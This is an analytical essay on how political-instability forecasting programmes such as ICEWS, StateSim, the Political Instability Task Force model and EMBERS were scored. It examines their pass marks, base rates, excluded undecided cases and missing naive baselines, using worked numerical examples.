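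The middle band had a bigger effect on the scores. Suppose a team makes 100 forecasts and 20 of the cases turn out to be rebellions. It says "yes" 12 times and is right 10 times. It says "no" 53 times and misses 2 rebellions. The other 35 forecasts fall in the middle and include 8 rebellions. If the evaluators ignore the middle, precision and recall are both 83% and accuracy is 94%. If they treat the 35 as "no" calls, recall drops to 50%, because the team gave warning of only half the rebellions.

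StateSim's published test excluded 30–40% of its predictions in this way. Bharathy and Silverman call the thresholds conservative and correctly note that fewer cases make precision and recall less stable. But a model tends to be undecided about the hardest cases, so leaving them out usually makes it look better. An evaluator who allows "no forecast" should at least publish how often each team used it and how many events occurred in those cases.

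The rule was also unclear for the intensity scale. Teams had to add up the probabilities of several levels, and the forecast was low, moderate or high intensity depending on which group of levels reached two-thirds. O'Brien does not specify which levels belong to each group. For Burma in the second quarter of 2005, the probabilities from the lowest level to the highest were 5%, 18%, 52% and 25%. The top two add up to 77% and the middle two to 70%, so the forecast could be "high" or "moderate" unless the groups are fixed beforehand.

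### The pass marks

O'Brien lists these minimum scores:

| Stage | Kind of prediction | Forecast window | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Backcast | 1 year | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Phase 1 | Backcast | 1–6 months | Above 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Real-time forecast | 1–3 months | Above 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Phase 3 | Real-time forecast | 1 month | Above 85% | 80% | 70% |

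Lockheed Martin's announcement of its contract gave accuracy as the target, but for most events accuracy was the least demanding of the three measures. If an event occurs in a share *b* of all cases, a model with exactly 80% recall and 70% precision misses the event in 0.2*b* of all cases. It also raises false alarms in about 0.34*b*, because three of every ten "yes" calls are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore about 1 − 0.54*b*, which is below the 80% target only if the event occurs in more than 37% of cases. For rarer events, any team that met the recall and precision targets also met the accuracy target.

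None of the marks required a model to beat a naive baseline. If most rebellions last for years, a model could reach all three by forecasting that each country will stay as it is, without predicting the start of any rebellion.

DARPA also scored only each team's best three of the five kinds of event. A model with an independent 50% chance of passing on each kind would have a 12.5% chance of passing on three named in advance, but a 50% chance of passing on at least three of the five. O'Brien's statement that DARPA would score and report the best forecasts for three events suggests that the teams did not have to name the three beforehand.

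Lockheed Martin's system qualified on rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, and the intensity scale. Schrodt, whose group worked on the system, later wrote that it had passed on five indicators. O'Brien's account, which is more specific and closer to the test, does not list domestic or international crises among the passes.

Much less is public about the teams that failed. Schrodt mentions "several prime contractors" and a variety of approaches. Another contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, won an ICEWS contract for $5,983,480 on 28 September 2007, according to SAM Daily's *ICEWS* (2007). That is more than four times the sum Lockheed Martin announced, though the two figures may cover different phases. Without the other teams' methods and scores, nobody can tell whether a whole type of model failed or only certain versions of it.

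### Bangladesh, eleven days late

At the end of 2006, Bangladesh's main parties were fighting over how to run an election due in January. The test window closed on 31 December. On 11 January 2007, the president declared a state of emergency, and a new government took office with the army's backing.

The official ground truth contains no insurgency in Bangladesh, but in O'Brien's illustration the probability of one in the last quarter of 2006 is 0.9999. If that was a real forecast, it counted as a false alarm, although it would have been useful to an officer who read it in December. StateSim also showed a growing risk, which its designers later cited as evidence in the model's favour.

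Moving the deadline would not have settled the matter. O'Brien defines an insurgency as organised opposition that aims to overthrow the government, which seems to exclude coups because an army is part of the state. But Bharathy and Silverman count coups as insurgencies, and they report two cases of insurgency in the official record for Thailand, where the army had openly seized power in September 2006. The coders therefore probably counted coups. If DARPA had kept "regime changes" from its original list, the coders would have had an obvious category for both countries.

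Coders would still have had to decide whether to believe the Bangladeshi army, which never called its intervention a coup. Bharathy and Silverman cite analysts who thought it was one and suggested that the army feared sanctions, cuts in aid and the loss of its role in UN peacekeeping. If coders accept official descriptions, a government can keep an event out of the record by describing it as something else.

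One disputed case can decide whether a model passes. A model that predicts "yes" ten times and is right seven times has a precision of exactly 70%. If the coders reclassify one hit as a false alarm, precision falls to 60% and the model fails. If they reclassify one false alarm as a hit, precision rises to 80%.

### Forecasting in real time

After the backcasts, DARPA planned to grade real-time forecasts, and O'Brien's schedule for the second phase included nine monthly ones. The required accuracy rose from above 80% to above 85%, but the forecast window shrank from as much as six months to no more than three, and then to one. Most countries change little from one month to the next, so the later tests were not necessarily harder, and the shorter forecasts left commanders less time to act.

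Pacific Command asked for forecasts two to three years ahead, and DARPA added them as an objective. But DARPA planned to award the second-phase contracts in March 2009 and decide on the third phase in June 2010, so no two-year forecast from the second phase could have reached its target date before the decision.

Real-time forecasting came later. By 2012, Ward and colleagues were receiving newly coded events every month and forecasting three months ahead. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) described monthly forecasts up to six months ahead.

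In the 2008 briefing, O'Brien concluded that the Defense Department still had no reliable, validated way to answer social and cultural questions about its operations, and he proposed a more ambitious test for simulations, which he called a "proving ground." For each question, such as when foreign troops reduce an insurgency, modellers would train on three countries or conflicts and be tested on a fourth that the government had withheld. They would also be tested on a question they had never seen. This would be harder than predicting two more years in the same 29 countries, because a model could not succeed by learning which places are always violent.

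The proposed pass mark has a flaw, though. O'Brien wanted a simulation's average output, such as the number of violent acts, to be within 30% of the truth, but the formula in the briefing averages the errors of the individual runs. Suppose there were really 100 violent acts and two runs produce 50 and 150. Their average is exactly right, but their average error is 50%, so the simulation fails. This penalises a model for showing that history could have gone differently, which Lustick saw as the purpose of running it many times.

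DARPA is now setting pass marks again. Its *Art of Novel Signals* (2026) answers questions from companies that want to build a conflict-forecasting system from sources such as local radio. The system must reach a precision of about 80%, then use the new signals to raise it to 90% and cut false alarms within countries by roughly half. An independent organisation must validate the metrics, which cover the kinds of events recorded in ACLED, a public database of political violence and protest. The forecasts extend only from five days to two weeks ahead, and DARPA sets no pass mark for recall. When a company asked how DARPA would measure recall, among other things, DARPA repeated its precision targets and told bidders to justify their own choice of metrics. Without a recall target, a system could meet the precision targets by issuing a few warnings about well-known ongoing wars.

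## Scoring the forecasts: how often the models foresaw unrest

StateSim's designers published scores for their simulated countries alone, without the statistical models that Lockheed Martin combined them with. They built models of Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, and a DARPA contractor ran them for the twelve quarters from 2004 to 2006. The models backcast five kinds of event for each country and quarter, making 240 backcasts in all. Silverman and colleagues report 88% accuracy, 68% precision and 84% recall.

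### What an accuracy of 88% is worth

These three figures determine the base rate, *b*, which is the share of cases in which an event occurred. StateSim missed 16% of the events, or 0.16*b* of all cases, and correctly predicted the other 0.84*b*. Because 32% of its "yes" calls were wrong, its false alarms came to 0.84*b* × 32/68, or about 0.395*b*. The misses and false alarms add up to 0.555*b*, which must equal the 12% of all calls that were wrong, so *b* is about 22%. Forecasting "no event" every time would have been right about 78% of the time.

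StateSim beat that forecast by ten points of accuracy, and it called most of the events, which a forecast of "never" cannot do. If the evaluators counted all 240 cases, 43 hits, 8 misses, 20 false alarms and 169 correct "no" calls reproduce the three scores. (One fewer hit and one more correct "no" would fit equally well.)

The precision of 68% is just under DARPA's mark of 70%, but StateSim did not fail a test, because DARPA applied its marks to each contractor's whole system. The gap is also small enough that precision would have been 45 out of 63, or 71%, if coders had counted two of the 20 false alarms as real events. If the 63 "yes" calls were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true precision would run from about 55% to 79%. The interval is probably wider, because many of the calls concerned the same conflict in successive quarters and so were not independent.

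At least a fifth of the 240 cases also fall outside DARPA's final list of events. Bharathy and Silverman list StateSim's five events as rebellion, insurgency, domestic political crisis, violence between groups, and state repression. DARPA's final list had international crises instead of repression. The StateSim team may have used an earlier list, since DARPA originally wanted to include government repression.

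Silverman and colleagues say that the statistical teams did better, based on ROC curves. These curves show how the share of events correctly forecast and the share of quiet cases wrongly forecast as events change with the threshold for a "yes". The statistical teams may have done better partly because their set included easier countries.

Bharathy and Silverman had earlier defended StateSim's scores by pointing out that they clearly beat a coin toss. A coin toss is a weak baseline here, because forecasting "no" in all 240 cases would have been right more than three-quarters of the time.

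### The undecided cases

The scores that Bharathy and Silverman published in 2012 leave out the 30–40% of predictions that were neither "yes" nor "no". Silverman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their figures are for "all these forecasts", which suggests that they left nothing out. But the 2020 figures probably leave out the undecided cases too, since their 88% accuracy for four countries lies between the 2012 figures for Bangladesh (87%) and Thailand (89%). This can't be confirmed from the percentages, because 144 scored cases can give the same three percentages as 240.

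| | All 240 cases scored | 96 undecided cases left out | 96 undecided cases counted as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 43 | 26 | 26 |
| Misses | 8 | 5 | 26 |
| False alarms | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct "no" calls | 169 | 101 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Precision | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Recall | 84% | 84% | 50% |

If 40% of the cases were undecided, StateSim made a definite and correct call in 127 of the 240 cases, or 53%. The figure rises to about 57% if 35% were undecided, and to 62% if 30% were. Comparing these figures with the 78% for "never" would be unfair, because an undecided case is not a wrong call.

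Counting the undecided cases as "no" is fairer, since an officer who receives no warning will usually act as if the forecast were "no". The last column does this, assuming that events were as common among the undecided cases as among the others. Accuracy hardly changes, but recall falls to 50%. Events were probably more common among the undecided cases, since the model's output showed at least some risk there, and this would make recall even lower.

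Bharathy and Silverman suggest that the undecided band reflects StateSim's limited ability to tell events from non-events for some kinds of event, and they name violence between groups and state repression. Publishing a score for each kind of event would have been more useful than one overall figure, because a planner might have had good reason to trust the model about separatists but not about riots between religious groups.

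### Bangladesh and Thailand

Bharathy and Silverman give separate scores for two of the four countries:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 87% | 66% | 81% |
| Thailand | 89% | 68% | 75% |

These figures must be averages of several scores, because no whole numbers of hits and errors in 60 cases produce them. A precision of 66%, for example, requires at least 29 "yes" calls, ten of them wrong, and ten errors in 60 cases would already lower accuracy to 83%. The table's heading labels the figures as means, presumably over the kinds of event or over repeated runs. If they are means over kinds of event, a kind with two "yes" calls counted as much as one with twelve. Bharathy and Silverman report no rebellion in Bangladesh, so recall for rebellion there was undefined and could not be included in an average.

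Recall for the four countries together was higher than for either of these two, so if the procedure was the same, Sri Lanka and Vietnam raised it. Sri Lanka probably accounts for the increase, because the Tamil Tigers had been fighting there since the 1980s and a forecast of rebellion was likely to be correct.

Thailand was a harder test. Violence flared up in the Muslim south in January 2004, at the start of the test period, and the simulated likelihood of rebellion rose steeply in the second quarter of that year. It then stayed high apart from a dip after the tsunami. The team had tuned the model only on earlier years, so this is the closest StateSim came to predicting the start of a conflict.

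But two facts weaken the result. The climb came a quarter after the first attacks. The country experts also answered their questionnaires after the ICEWS contracts began in late 2007, so they already knew what had happened in the south when they rated conditions in the training years. An expert rating how willing the Thai prime minister was to use force in 2003 would almost certainly have remembered what he did in 2004.

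StateSim's forecasts of insurgency, which for these two countries meant coups, got the timing wrong. The simulated likelihood rose in both countries until the end of 2006. Bharathy and Silverman concede that the dates were wrong but argue that the model had the right mechanism, in which corruption, political crisis and a government's loss of legitimacy lead to a military takeover. The Bangladeshi army's intervention eleven days after the test ended partly supports that argument. But a likelihood that climbs for three years will be near its peak whenever a coup comes, and if none comes, the model's designers can still say that the risk was real. Thailand had also had about ten successful coups since 1932. Low likelihoods in countries or years without coups would be stronger evidence for the model.

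The team also scored smaller parts of the model, such as the prime minister's decisions. In the test data, the real Thai prime minister made 52 decisions affecting the Muslim minority, and the simulated one made 56. Of the simulated decisions, 77% were hostile, 4% neutral and 20% friendly, compared with 71%, 4% and 24% of the real ones. The proportions are close, but the comparison ignores the order of the decisions. A program that picked decisions at random, with a three in four chance of a hostile one, would match about as well, even if it raided villages in the months when the real government was offering talks.

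Simulated grievance did less well when compared with its real-world proxy, deaths and injuries in the conflict. Bharathy and Silverman compared the two series using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of dates on which they move in the same direction minus the share on which they move in opposite directions. Tau averaged 0.24 over 30 runs, so grievance and casualties agreed on about 62% of the pairs. The runs agreed much better with one another, with an average tau of 0.62. Bharathy and Silverman call the match with the real data fairly good for a time series, and note that about half of the simulated runs were outliers to the same degree as the real data. The match is still weak support for simulated grievance, which helps to drive the simulated followers towards rebellion.

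### Sixteen events

*Wired* reported a result for ICEWS as a whole, from an article O'Brien published in 2010. As Duck of Minerva quotes the result, the ICEWS modellers forecast four of 16 events to the correct quarter and nine within the year. Each event was a rebellion, a political upheaval or an outbreak of ethnic violence. O'Brien's article covers the first two phases of the programme, according to *ICEWS Publications*, a list of the project's papers. ICEWS was built mostly from statistical models, so the result provides very little evidence about how simulated societies perform on their own.

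Four out of 16 is 25%, and nine out of 16 is 56%, but both figures are rough because there were so few events. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates consistent with the result, runs from about 7% to 52% for the quarter and from about 30% to 80% for the year. Narrowing the interval to ten points on either side would take roughly 100 events, or six tests of this size.

Lockheed Martin's system passed the first phase's recall mark of 80%. If it had predicted 80% of such events in the right quarter, the chance of getting four or fewer out of 16 would have been about three in a million, so the two results can't measure the same thing. Most likely, the official test counted every quarter of a continuing conflict, so that a two-year rebellion gave eight chances of a hit, whereas the 16 events were separate outbreaks.

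The length of the forecast period matters too. O'Brien's 2008 briefing also scores Lockheed Martin's system by the quarter. Scored this way, the system met the targets for rebellion, insurgency and the intensity scale but fell slightly short on ethnic and religious violence. It had met that target in the main results, which were apparently scored over longer periods.

A forecast that covers a whole year is easier to get right by luck. A forecaster who named the same ten volatile countries every January would be right about many of the year's outbreaks. *Wired* reported the nine successes but not the false alarms, so readers can't tell how much better the forecasts were than such a list.

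### Starting and continuing

Most political violence in any quarter continues from the quarter before, so a forecaster can score well without a model by predicting that recent conditions will continue.

Forecasts in the first phase of ICEWS looked six months ahead, so a forecaster who simply copied the latest known situation would be copying the one from two quarters earlier. Suppose that five of the conflicts in StateSim's four countries began during the three test years, five ended, and everything else continued. The copied forecast would be wrong for two quarters after each change, giving ten misses and ten false alarms.

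| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateSim, all 240 cases scored | 43 | 8 | 20 | 88% | 68% | 84% |
| "Never" | 0 | 51 | 0 | 79% | none | 0% |
| "Same as six months earlier" (invented) | 41 | 10 | 10 | 92% | 80% | 80% |

In this example the copied forecast meets DARPA's targets for accuracy, precision and recall without predicting any onset. It would fail with twice as many changes, so the result depends on how stable the countries were. The comparison is a little unfair to StateSim, which ran from the end of 2003 with only the tsunami added, while the copied forecast uses new information every quarter. A fairer baseline would assume that each country stayed as it was in the last quarter of 2003. This would be easy to calculate from the coded record, and StateSim would have to beat it to show that the simulation added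 something.

In O'Brien's illustrative forecasts for Bangladesh, 24 of the 40 calls were constant, because the calls for three types of event stayed the same in all eight quarters. The probability of a domestic political crisis was always at least 89%, the probability of rebellion was at most 0.5%, and the probability of ethnic or religious violence was at most 0.05%. These calls could all be correct, and useful to someone who knew little about the country, without warning of any change.

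A later statistical model from one of the ICEWS groups shows the difference between continuing conflicts and onsets more exactly. Ward and colleagues forecast civil conflict month by month around the world, and in 2013 they reported an accuracy of 94% on data they had not used to fit the model, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 70%. The test data contained 2,067 country-months, 286 of them with a conflict. "Never" would have scored 86%, so the model did well by that standard. But only four conflicts began during the test, and the model gave them these probabilities in the month they started:

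| Conflict | Start | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.044% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.037% |

With a threshold of 50%, all 199 conflicts the model correctly predicted were already under way, and it missed every new one. Lowering the threshold to 10% would have flagged Senegal and Nigeria but raised false alarms from 33 to 117. No usable threshold would have flagged Libya, because the model put its chance of conflict at about 1 in 2,300.

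The model made 120 errors in all. Forecasting that each month would be the same as the last would have been wrong four times for the new conflicts and once for each conflict that ended. About two dozen conflicts were under way at any time, so this method could hardly have made more than 30 errors. Ward's group had the harder task of forecasting up to six months ahead. But a forecast based on the situation six months earlier would be wrong at most six times per change, so it would take at least 20 changes to reach 120 errors.

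Ward and colleagues deliberately did not compare their results with a baseline that merely repeats the past. They explain in a footnote that such a model cannot be a theoretical or explanatory model of the onset of rare events. They are right that it explains nothing, but it would still show how much of a score comes from facts that any newspaper reader knows. A theory of why wars begin should be able to improve on that.

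The forecasts look much worse when only onsets are scored. Ward and colleagues took a well-known statistical model of civil war by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, fitted to data up to 1999, and used it to predict new wars from 2000 to 2009. Wars began in 40 of the 1,310 country-years. With a threshold of 50%, the model predicted two of the 40, both in Nigeria, and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, it predicted 15 and raised 245 false alarms, so about 94% of its warnings were wrong. Fearon and Laitin had not built the model for forecasting, and Ward's group extended it by letting each country's risk accumulate until a war broke out, which inflated the later warnings. Still, this was among the most cited work on civil war, and the result suggests how hard onsets are to predict.

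The ICEWS statisticians had met the same problem a year earlier. In 2012, Ward and colleagues reported Brier scores between 0.03 and 0.08 for the five events on data outside the training set. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen case with an event a higher probability than one without, was between 0.92 and 0.98, while random guessing would give 0.5. Because the same few countries had most of the events, a model could reach such figures largely by ranking countries correctly.

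Ward and colleagues had improved their models until they did well on both the training data and the test data, and they warned that this could cause "second-order over-fitting", in which a model suits one particular test set and no other. So they also tried their insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using records they received after they had finished modelling. The Philippines and India had the highest predicted risk, and both had insurgencies. These forecasts were correct but unsurprising, because Maoists had been fighting in both countries since the late 1960s. Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia also had high predicted risks. None had a coded insurgency, though all three had some insurgent attacks. The model also forecast a fairly high risk in Nepal, where nothing happened.

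### How the passing team combined its models

Lockheed Martin's team used Lustick's and Silverman's simulations, the statistical models from Washington and Kansas, and models by Steve Shellman at the College of William and Mary, one of them Bayesian. The team fed the probabilities from all of them into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables learned from past cases.

An invented example with two models shows how this works. In 200 past cases, a statistical model and an agent-based model each said "yes" or "no" to rebellion, and the network recorded what happened:

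| Statistical model | Agent-based model | Cases | Rebellions | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Yes | No | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| No | Yes | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| No | No | 160 | 2 | 1% |

When both models predict rebellion in a new case, the network forecasts a 90% chance of one. For a country that nobody has simulated, the network relies on the statistical model alone, whose "yes" forecasts were correct in 23 of 30 cases, or 77%. DARPA's rule counts both 90% and 77% as "yes". The agent-based model changes the result when it disagrees with a statistical "yes", because the combined forecast then drops to 50%, which counts as no forecast. Withdrawing these warnings raises precision from 77% to 90%, but half of them were about real rebellions.

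Most of the 29 countries in ICEWS had no agent-based model. Lustick's group covered six countries and Silverman's four, so between 19 and 23 had none, depending on how much the two sets overlapped. For those countries the combined forecast came from statistics alone.

In a briefing, O'Brien presents the team's hypothesis that the combination of models beats any single model because different models do well in different countries. The evidence is a comparison of errors in forecasting rebellion in 2005 and 2006. O'Brien also compares the University of Washington's model with Shellman's Bayesian model country by country, and each is better in some places. Both models are statistical, so this comparison supports combining models in general but gives no particular reason to include simulated societies.

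To measure what the agent-based models added, the team would have had to score the combination with and without them on the countries they covered. O'Brien compares the combination only with each model on its own. The simulations may have helped, since they covered countries that were hard to forecast, where a second forecast is most useful. Or the network may have learned to give them almost no weight, and the final score would look much the same.

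Another risk is that if the network learns its weights from the same years used to tune the component models, it will favour the model that fits those years most closely, which may simply be the one with the most settings. Tuning each model on early years and training the network on the models' predictions for a later year avoids this. DARPA had released records up to 2004, and StateSim's team tuned on data up to 2003, so the team could have used 2004 this way. That would also explain why StateSim has predictions for a year that DARPA had not withheld.

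O'Brien's briefing also notes that where one model missed a rebellion, some other model picked it up, "except for Bangladesh". This implies that the official record contained a rebellion there that every model missed. In the illustrative forecasts, the probability never exceeded 0.5%. Bharathy and Silverman, however, count Bangladesh among StateSim's successes because the country had no separatist conflict, in reality or in the simulation. They may have used a different version of the record. If O'Brien's version is the official one, some of the "no" forecasts counted as correct in StateSim's score were misses.

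In later years the forecasting system relied less on the simulations. Lockheed Martin's product page still describes a mixture of statistical and agent-based models. But by 2020 Silverman and colleagues, who had supplied one of the two sets of simulations, wrote that the ICEWS forecasts for 177 countries came from an ensemble of statistical models (regressions, neural networks and Bayesian classifiers).

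### Lustick's later tests

After ICEWS, Lustick's group kept testing its simulated countries with money from the Office of Naval Research. In *Using Empirical Data to Test Theoretically Grounded Operationalizations of Protest*, Alcorn, Garces and Lustick compared simulated versions of Bangladesh, Egypt, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Venezuela with event data from W-ICEWS, the worldwide successor to ICEWS. They measured week-to-week changes in "medium hostility".

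This design is stricter than the original because it scores only changes. A model gets no credit for having learned that Pakistan is more violent than Thailand, and "same as last week" predicts no change at all. The design is also much noisier, because weekly counts of news events rise when foreign reporters arrive and fall when they leave. Even a perfect model of Pakistani politics would match those counts only loosely.

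The group's public summary describes this design but gives no scores. Readers of the full paper should check whether it reports results separately for each country and how many versions the group tried. The test concerned rules for deciding when the simulated citizens' identities amount to a protest. If the group tried several rules on the same weeks and kept the best, that rule's score would mean little until it was tested on other weeks.

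Lustick Consulting's *V-SAFT Verification & Validation Report* describes a longer exercise. From August 2012 to December 2013 the group wrote six quarterly reports containing the state of the system, its input data and its forecasts, which were made in advance. During that period, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, and mass protests against the Thai government began that autumn. The reports from early 2013 should show whether the simulated likelihood of a takeover in Egypt was already higher than usual.

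The group returned to the Egyptian military takeover of July 2013 after it had happened. In a study listed with Lustick's *Making sense of Social Radar*, Garces, Reichert and Lustick used the simulated Egypt to look for paths that led to a similar takeover. They offered this as a proof of concept for studying rare events. The study may show how such a takeover could come about, but the modellers already knew the outcome when they began.

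Lustick Consulting also held sessions with two experts, Allen Hicken and David Faris, who found the approach compelling for Egypt, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. Their approval is evidence of face validity, and Hicken's was not independent because he co-authored the group's forecasts for Thailand in 2011.

Domestic political crisis was one of the two kinds of ICEWS event on which Lockheed Martin's system had not passed, and the W-ICEWS program was still struggling to define it years later. In a paper on the University of Pennsylvania's page, Garces, Lustick and Brian Levey proposed replacing it with "destabilizing protest", meaning mainly non-violent unrest serious enough to need the attention of senior US policymakers. They built the new variable from ratings of regime fragility and counts of mass protests. They then tested forecasts of it with a statistical model based on social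 indicators, so the leading advocates of simulated countries also turned to statistics for this event.

By 2016 the group had a joint model of Syria and Iraq. Garces, McCauley and Lustick (2016) describe it in *Making Sense of Syraq* as a network model meant to help explain and forecast instability, and they published its validation separately, in a *Syraq Validation Report*. Any score for this model is subject to the opposite base-rate problem. Always forecasting no violence works well in a peaceful region, but Syria and Iraq had fighting almost every day in 2016, so always forecasting violence would have been close to perfect for any event defined as violence somewhere in the country. A demanding test would use events that did not happen every month, such as a city changing hands or a ceasefire lasting thirty days.

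## Checking whether forecasting skill lasts when conditions change

On 11 February 2011, the day Hosni Mubarak resigned as president of Egypt, Shachtman (2011) wrote in *Wired* that US agencies had spent more than $125 million on forecasting models, but apparently none had predicted the uprising. If one had, he wrote, officials were keeping the prediction quiet. The article was titled *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest*. One of the original ICEWS teams replied on its blog, Predictive Heuristics, that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time.

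The reply rebuts the criticism of ICEWS, but not of the other models funded with the $125 million. The criticism shows only that no agency had published a forecast of the uprising, not that the models were used to forecast it and got it wrong.

Neither side could show whether ICEWS would have predicted the uprising in Egypt if it had covered the Middle East. The nearest evidence is the same team's later worldwide model, which missed the wars in Libya and Syria. The blog gives Syria a one in ten chance in the month before its war began, but the team's published table has a similar figure for Nigeria and a far lower one for Syria.

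Even a clear miss on Egypt would have been weak evidence against a model, because a forecaster who gives each of 20 countries a 5% chance of an uprising should expect an uprising in one of them.

A single successful forecast isn't good evidence of lasting skill either. In June 2012, Paraguay's parliament removed the president. Analysts using ICEWS, which by then covered 177 countries, had forecast a possible domestic political crisis there three months earlier, according to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*. The example comes from a manager at Lockheed Martin, who gave no count of false alarms. If the system had wrongly warned of a crisis in only 5% of its countries, there would have been about nine false warnings at the time.

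### Four variables and a good decade

Stronger evidence comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded project that forecasts instability with statistics. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model with only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The model forecasts the start of instability two years ahead. Instability here includes civil wars, mass killings by the state, and "adverse regime changes" such as a coup against an elected government.

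Regime type had the largest effect. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions as in full autocracies.

The team worked as doctors do when they study a rare disease. They compared 117 onsets with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years, and the model classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases correctly. Their claim of "over 80% accuracy" rests on this comparison. Because they had built the model on these cases, they then asked how well an analyst could have used it from 1995 to 2004. For each year, the imaginary analyst estimated the weights from earlier years only and ranked all the world's stable countries by risk. Counting the top fifth as warnings gives these results:

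| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

Recall is 86%, but precision is only 7%. Accuracy is 81%, while never issuing a warning would have been right 98% of the time. In the matched sample, where a quarter of the cases were onsets, similar error rates gave a precision of about 60%, so the drop in precision comes almost entirely from the lower base rate.

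The ranking was still useful. Instability began about 24 times as often in country-years with a warning (7%) as in those without one (0.3%). This would greatly help a planner choose 25 countries to watch each year, but it would be of little use for predicting which two of them will collapse.

The test was also not fully independent of the data used to build the model. The analyst's weights came from earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables and the threshold of four neighbours using data up to 2003. They had tried many variables and several thresholds and kept the ones that worked best. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from those data. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure forecasting skill. The analyst could also use the outcomes of 1995 to forecast 1996, but someone forecasting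 two years ahead would not have known those outcomes.

Other political scientists later reassessed the model and found that its predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the years the original team had used for validation, and fell afterwards.

The reassessment found that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the fall in the model's forecasting skill. They were a plausible cause because the model rates full autocracies as the safest regimes, and Gaddafi's Libya and Assad's Syria both fit its description of one.

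According to slides from Schrodt's firm, Parus Analytics, the task force's forecasts, in active use since about 2005, are roughly 80% accurate. That figure is an area under the ROC curve, so it isn't comparable with the 81% above. A single figure for many years can also hide a decline in accuracy.

### Why withheld cases can mislead

Part of the peak in 1995–2004 may be luck. With 18 hits in 21 onsets, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 64% to 97%. The researchers also chose the variables with knowledge of those years, which probably contributed to the peak.

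The model's accuracy also varied with the kind of instability. By the team's list, nine of the 21 onsets in the test were regime changes without a civil war. When the team fitted the model to each kind separately, it correctly classified about 88% of regime changes and 80% of civil wars. A later period with more civil wars and fewer regime changes would therefore lower the score even if the causes of each stayed the same.

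The most serious problem is that the causes of instability can change. In this invented example, a model flags 200 of the 1,000 country-years in each of two periods, mostly in new democracies with bitter factions. In the first period, those countries are the main source of instability. In the second, popular uprisings break out in autocracies that the model rates as safe.

| | First period | Second period |
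|---|---|---|
| Onsets among the 200 with a warning | 16 | 10 |
| Onsets among the other 800 | 4 | 10 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 8% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% |

Suppose the evaluators withhold a random half of the first period. The model will have warned of about eight of the ten onsets in that half, a recall of 80%. This is a valid test of whether the model only memorised its training cases, but it can't detect a later change in what causes onsets, because the withheld cases have the same causes as the rest. False alarms make up most of the errors, so accuracy hardly changes between the periods, and someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice that the model had become much worse at predicting onsets.

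DARPA withheld the latest years of data to test ICEWS. This was a better design than a random split, but it measured only whether forecasting skill lasted two years.

### Forecasting protests before the newspapers

Live forecasts can't benefit from hindsight. IARPA required them in its Open Source Indicators programme, and a team of universities and companies led from Virginia Tech built one of the programme's systems, EMBERS. From November 2012, EMBERS emailed about 40 warnings a day of protests in ten Latin American countries, without human involvement. Analysts at MITRE, an independent research organisation, compiled a record of actual protests from newspapers and scored the warnings against it every month.

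Each EMBERS warning names a date, a city, a type of protest and the group expected to protest, and gives a probability. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) explain in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* how each of the first four earns up to one point. If EMBERS predicts a teachers' protest over wages, but nurses protest over wages two days later and 150 kilometres away, the date scores 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, the place 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.66, the type 1 and the group 0. The quality score is 2.37 out of 4.

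Under the basic rules, a warning can match any event in the same country within seven days, as long as it was sent before the newspaper report. This is generous, because in a country with several protests a week, a vague warning will usually match one. A warning sent after a protest but before the report could also count, though this is a minor problem because the average lead is more than a week.

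IARPA set targets for the end of each year. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report them with the results:

| Measure | Month 12: target, result | Month 24: target, result | Month 36: target, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the newspaper report (days) | 1, 3.89 | 3, 7.54 | 7, 9.76 |
| Probability score (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.60, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.89 | 0.85, 0.88 |
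| Quality score (out of 4) | 3.0, 2.57 | 3.25, 3.1 | 3.5, 3.4 |
| Recall | 50%, 80% | 65%, 65% | 80%, 79% |
| Precision | 50%, 59% | 65%, 94% | 80%, 87% |

EMBERS met all its targets except the quality target, which it missed every year, and the last recall target, which it missed by one point. Its skill held up for three years in live use, which no other result in this history matches. The team kept changing EMBERS during that time, so the record doesn't show how well the system would have forecast without those changes.

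Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared EMBERS with a base-rate model, which generated warnings from the rate of protests in the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, or 1.0 point higher if a match had to be within 300 kilometres. The two did about equally well in ordinary months, but EMBERS scored nearly half a point higher in months of major unrest, such as June 2013 in Brazil, when a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in the country's recent history.

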